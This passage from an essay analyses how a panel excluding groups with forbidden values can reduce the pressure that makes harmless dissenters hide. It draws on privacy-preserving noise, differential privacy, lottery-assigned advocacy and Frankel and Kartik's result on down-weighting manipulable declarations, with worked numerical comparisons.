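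Confidentiality is safer if nobody holds the answers. In the 1920s or early 1930s, a congressional committee reportedly threatened to subpoena data on individual carmakers from Ethelbert Stewart, the Commissioner of Labor Statistics. He replied that he would burn the data first. A body that counted values could destroy the ballots as soon as it had the totals. Or the groups could randomly alter some of their own answers before submitting them, as in randomised response, so that they never disclosed a reliable answer.

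This protection makes the count less accurate. *Binary Mechanisms under Privacy-Preserving Noise* (Pourbabaee and Echenique, 2024) studies people who report whether they want a public project, such as a library. A device flips each report with a fixed probability before the planner sees it, so anyone can blame an embarrassing answer on the device. Suppose the device flips 30 percent of reports, each person is equally likely to be for or against, and the majority decides. In a large group, the planner would make the wrong decision about 37 percent of the time. The error rate is this high because votes like these are usually close. Noise would seldom reverse a lopsided result, but the contentment groups are concerned with a small count, and noise distorts small counts the most.

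The counting body could instead collect accurate answers and add noise only to what it publishes. Abowd and Schmutte (2018) explain in *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* that someone with enough exact tables can reconstruct the individual records behind them. Differential privacy limits this by adding enough noise that the published figures hardly depend on any one record. The counting body can publish its method so that outsiders can check the protection. But more privacy always means less accuracy, and someone has to choose the balance. The noise protects only individual records, so a table of people could still reveal that one district is full of contentment lovers.

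Whoever runs the agency can also remove this protection. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department banned the Census Bureau from adding noise to its statistics, saying it wanted to maintain public confidence in the data. The bureau must now publish less detailed figures or withhold them, according to MTPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). An order like this couldn't remove noise that groups had added before they answered, because it affects only what the agency does with the answers it holds.

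People may start refusing to answer long before anyone proves a breach. In NPR's *How DOGE's push to amass data could hurt the reliability of future U.S. statistics* (2025), census workers describe people declining surveys and citing the government's handling of data. Even in 2018, 28 percent of people in one survey were very or extremely concerned that the bureau wouldn't keep their census answers confidential. A drafter should watch for falling participation in the secret ballot and insist that the counting body publish every request for access to its records, including the ones it refuses. In the American case, such a request came more than two years before the law changed.

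### Protect argument

A secret ballot can show how many people value contentment, but not why. To explain why, someone has to defend contentment in public, and the panel may conclude that the defender values it. The drafters could forbid the panel to draw that conclusion. Bentham might have published his essay if he had been sure nobody would hold it against him.

Defending a value is often evidence of holding it, and a panel that had promised to ignore that evidence would still know it. If half of the 100 contentment groups would defend contentment at a hearing, along with 5 percent of the other 900 groups, then 50 of the 95 defenders would hold the value. That is 53 percent, compared with 10 percent of all groups.

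The drafters could weaken the evidence by having a secret lottery assign 40 percent of all groups to defend contentment. The lottery would assign 40 of the 100 contentment groups, and half of the remaining 60 would volunteer, making 70 defenders. It would also assign 360 of the other 900 groups, and 27 more would volunteer, making 387. Only 15 percent of the defenders would hold the value, so the panel could learn very little from a defence.

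Many of these speakers would be devil's advocates, who tend to stimulate less original thinking than sincere dissenters do. The lottery also protects arguments better than testimony. A contentment group could speak without revealing what it values, but it would identify itself if it produced 40 years of records. If the lottery also covered defences of cruelty, a cruel group could use the hearings to recruit. The drafters could exclude cruelty from the lottery with little loss to the inquiry, but they would then have to decide which arguments count as a defence of it.

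How people speak may best show whether the protection works. If every defence of contentment begins with the speaker saying they don't personally care for it, speakers still expect the audience to draw conclusions about what they value. The protection has failed completely if the panel quotes a speech from the hearings in its reasons for excluding somebody.

### Give declarations less weight than they seem to deserve

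Ignoring a defence of contentment would be one case of a more general policy. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) show that anyone who makes decisions using information that people can distort should commit to giving it less weight than it seems to warrant. Their examples include search engines, whose rankings website owners try to manipulate, and banks, whose customers try to improve their credit scores.

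Suppose the panel allots garden land according to how strongly each group says it loves gardens. In Frankel and Kartik's model, what a group declares is

declaration = true value + m × β × γ

Here β is the weight the panel gives to declarations, so a group gains more by exaggerating when β is high. γ is how readily this group exaggerates, and m is how easy exaggeration is for everyone. If γ were the same for all groups, the panel could subtract the exaggeration. Because γ varies, a strong declaration may come from a group of keen gardeners or from a group with few scruples.

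A naive panel would take declarations at face value, giving them a weight of 1. Once it noticed that groups were exaggerating, it would reduce the weight to what the new declarations justified. Groups would then exaggerate less, and the panel would adjust again. In Frankel and Kartik's numerical example, the weight and the declarations are consistent with each other at a weight of 0.68, where no other weight would look better to the panel given what groups are declaring.

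But the best weight is lower, at 0.59. The panel's error, measured by the average squared gap between what a group gets and what it truly values, has two parts. Some of it is information loss, because exaggeration makes declarations a poor guide. The rest is misallocation, because the panel doesn't make the best use of the declarations it has. These figures follow from their formulas:

| Weight on declarations | Information loss | Misallocation | Total error |
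|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

Misallocation is lowest at a weight of 0.68, so reducing the weight slightly from there hardly increases misallocation. It noticeably reduces exaggeration, so the panel gains more than it loses. If the panel ignored declarations altogether, every group would tell the truth, but the panel would not use what they said.

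The panel must commit to the lower weight in advance. Once groups exaggerate less, their declarations should get a weight of 0.74, and a panel free to change its mind would be tempted to switch to that weight. Groups that foresaw this would go back to exaggerating. Ali and Bénabou would limit publicity for a similar reason.

An exclusion rule doesn't fit this model exactly, because exclusion is all or nothing and Frankel and Kartik consider only rules that change in proportion to the declaration. They also assume that everyone wants to look better on the same scale. Their result can reverse if the decision maker cares enough about γ itself, since higher stakes reveal more about who is willing to exaggerate. A panel might want to know that to catch impostors, but honest groups pretend too, so the panel still couldn't tell them from the impostors.

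Still, the general idea carries over easily. The panel could commit to judging every declared love of contentment as though no dissenter were hiding, so that speaking up would not become riskier as other dissenters fell silent. The panel should also give less credit for a declared love of art, because dissenters lie to get that credit.

Frankel and Kartik add that a decision maker should most reduce the weight given to whatever is easiest to manipulate. A credit score, for example, should rely relatively more on the length of a customer's credit history if that is harder to change than her current borrowing. This supports judging groups by their conduct, because it is harder for a group to invent a long record of leaving its neighbours alone than to rewrite a declaration.

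The drawback is that the panel will sometimes admit a group that its evidence suggests it should reject. Officials will complain, correctly, that they have to ignore useful information. Such complaints are to be expected if the policy is working. The drafters should worry if the complaints stop and a review finds that declarations are affecting verdicts as much as the evidence justifies, because the panel has probably abandoned its commitment.

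### Deliberate first and exclude last

The drafters could also have the panel wait until the reflection has begun before it excludes any group. Otherwise, it has to judge groups' values when people know least about them. The delay would also let the panel hear the case for contentment, and it may find that it had mistaken a harmless value for a dangerous one.

Waiting also has drawbacks. Groups that an earlier rule would have excluded can take part in the deliberation and may influence the final rule. Compromise may also become harder. Forethought points out that the same bargaining procedure can produce very different results at different times. People who mainly want ordinary comforts might be easy to satisfy today, but once they are very rich, each further gain may matter to them as much as the last.

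The main objection to delaying exclusion is that groups can see it coming. A group that could lose everything in the year 3000 for something it said in 2100 has almost as much reason to hide its values as one that will be judged next week. Delay helps only if the group expects the deliberation to improve its chances.

Suppose every dissenter thinks there is an even chance that the arguments will completely clear its value before the verdict. The risk of speaking then halves, from 0.2 + 0.6h to 0.1 + 0.3h, and the share of dissenters who hide settles at about 14 percent instead of 50. But if most of them expect nobody to dare defend contentment, they have no reason for this optimism, and by hiding they help make that expectation true. Deliberating first therefore helps only if dissenters can argue safely. The panel should also promise to base its verdict only on conduct and on declarations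 made after the deliberation, although it can't make anyone forget what was said during it.

An anonymous survey in the first few years would show whether groups believed the promise. If many more groups chose contentment in the survey than admitted to it in the debate, they would already be preparing for the verdict. A drafter should also be concerned if open dissent declined as the verdict approached.

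### What the changes do to the 1,000 groups

In the original example, the risk of speaking is 0.2 when nobody hides and rises by up to 0.6 as dissenters fall silent. The share who hide settles at

h = base risk / (1 − feedback)

provided that this is no more than 1. A narrow definition, published rulings and a focus on conduct should mainly reduce the base risk. Protecting argument and giving declarations less weight should mainly reduce the feedback. The table shows what would happen if the drafters cut the base risk to 0.05, the feedback to 0.2, or both:

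| Base risk | Feedback | Dissenters who hide | Dissenters wrongly excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 50% | 25 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 25% | 19 |
| 0.05 | 0.6 | 12.5% | 11 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 6% | 6 |

Cutting the base risk helps more here, but it wouldn't always. If the feedback had started at 0.9, cutting the base risk to 0.05 would still leave half the dissenters hiding, while cutting the feedback to 0.2 would leave only a quarter. A drafter who can fund only one reform therefore needs some idea of why groups are afraid.

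None of these changes excludes any of the 20 forbidden groups. They all still lie and get their shares, because the example assumes that hiding always works.

### Comparing the rule with a narrower one and with none

Before adopting a rule, the drafters should compare it with a narrower version and with having no exclusion rule at all. They could do so in five steps:

1. Decide how many harmless groups they would be willing to exclude to keep out one forbidden group. They should do this before they see any results, so that they can't adjust the answer to suit the rule they prefer.
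2. Write descriptions of invented groups, some harmless and some not, and ask trial panels to apply each rule to them. The share of harmless dissenters that a panel excludes is an estimate of the base risk. To estimate the feedback, tell some of the panels, chosen at random, that very few groups admit to the value.
3. Have outsiders whom the real groups trust ask them anonymously what they value and what they would declare under each rule. The difference is the information that each rule would remove from the count.
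4. Ask the same groups which arguments and records they would withhold. Nobody can convert these into a number of groups, so the drafters should list them separately.
5. Estimate how many forbidden groups each rule would exclude, assuming that they lie whenever lying pays.

Suppose the panel in the example with 1,000 groups detects one false declaration in ten. The narrower rule cuts the base risk from 0.2 to 0.05 and leaves the feedback at 0.6, but it covers only 15 of the 20 forbidden groups.

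Some forbidden groups would no longer lie. A lie now secures a share worth 1 only nine times in ten, so it doesn't pay for a group whose cost of hiding is above 0.9. If the forbidden groups' costs vary evenly from 0 to 1, as the dissenters' do, about two of the 20 would admit their value under the drafted rule, and the panel would exclude them. It would also catch about two of the 18 that lied, making four. Under the narrower rule, the same calculation gives about three of the 15. The results would be roughly:

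| | Drafted rule | Narrower rule | No rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless groups excluded | 29 | 5 | 0 |
| Forbidden groups excluded | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Dissenters who hide from the panel | 25 | 0 | 0 |

Compared with no rule, the narrower rule excludes nearly two harmless groups for every forbidden one. The drafted rule keeps out about one more forbidden group than the narrower rule does, but it also excludes 24 more harmless groups and leaves 25 dissenters out of the count. Drafters willing to exclude ten harmless groups to stop one forbidden group should therefore choose the narrower rule, while those willing to exclude only one should have no rule.

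The comparison is sensitive to the panel's mistakes. If the panel also wrongly accused 2 percent of the 880 ordinary groups of lying, each rule would exclude about 18 more harmless groups. The narrower rule would then exclude about eight harmless groups for every forbidden one, which the same drafters would only just accept. The column for no rule is also a little too favourable, because some groups would still hide their values from their neighbours, and others might profess cruelty in the hope of being paid to stop, unless a separate ban on such payments prevented it.

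Some drafters may think a cruel group so dangerous that they would give up 50 harmless groups to stop it. By this calculation they should choose the drafted rule, but it would still admit 16 of the 20 forbidden groups. They therefore have even more reason to focus on detecting and stopping cruel conduct after the shares are allotted.
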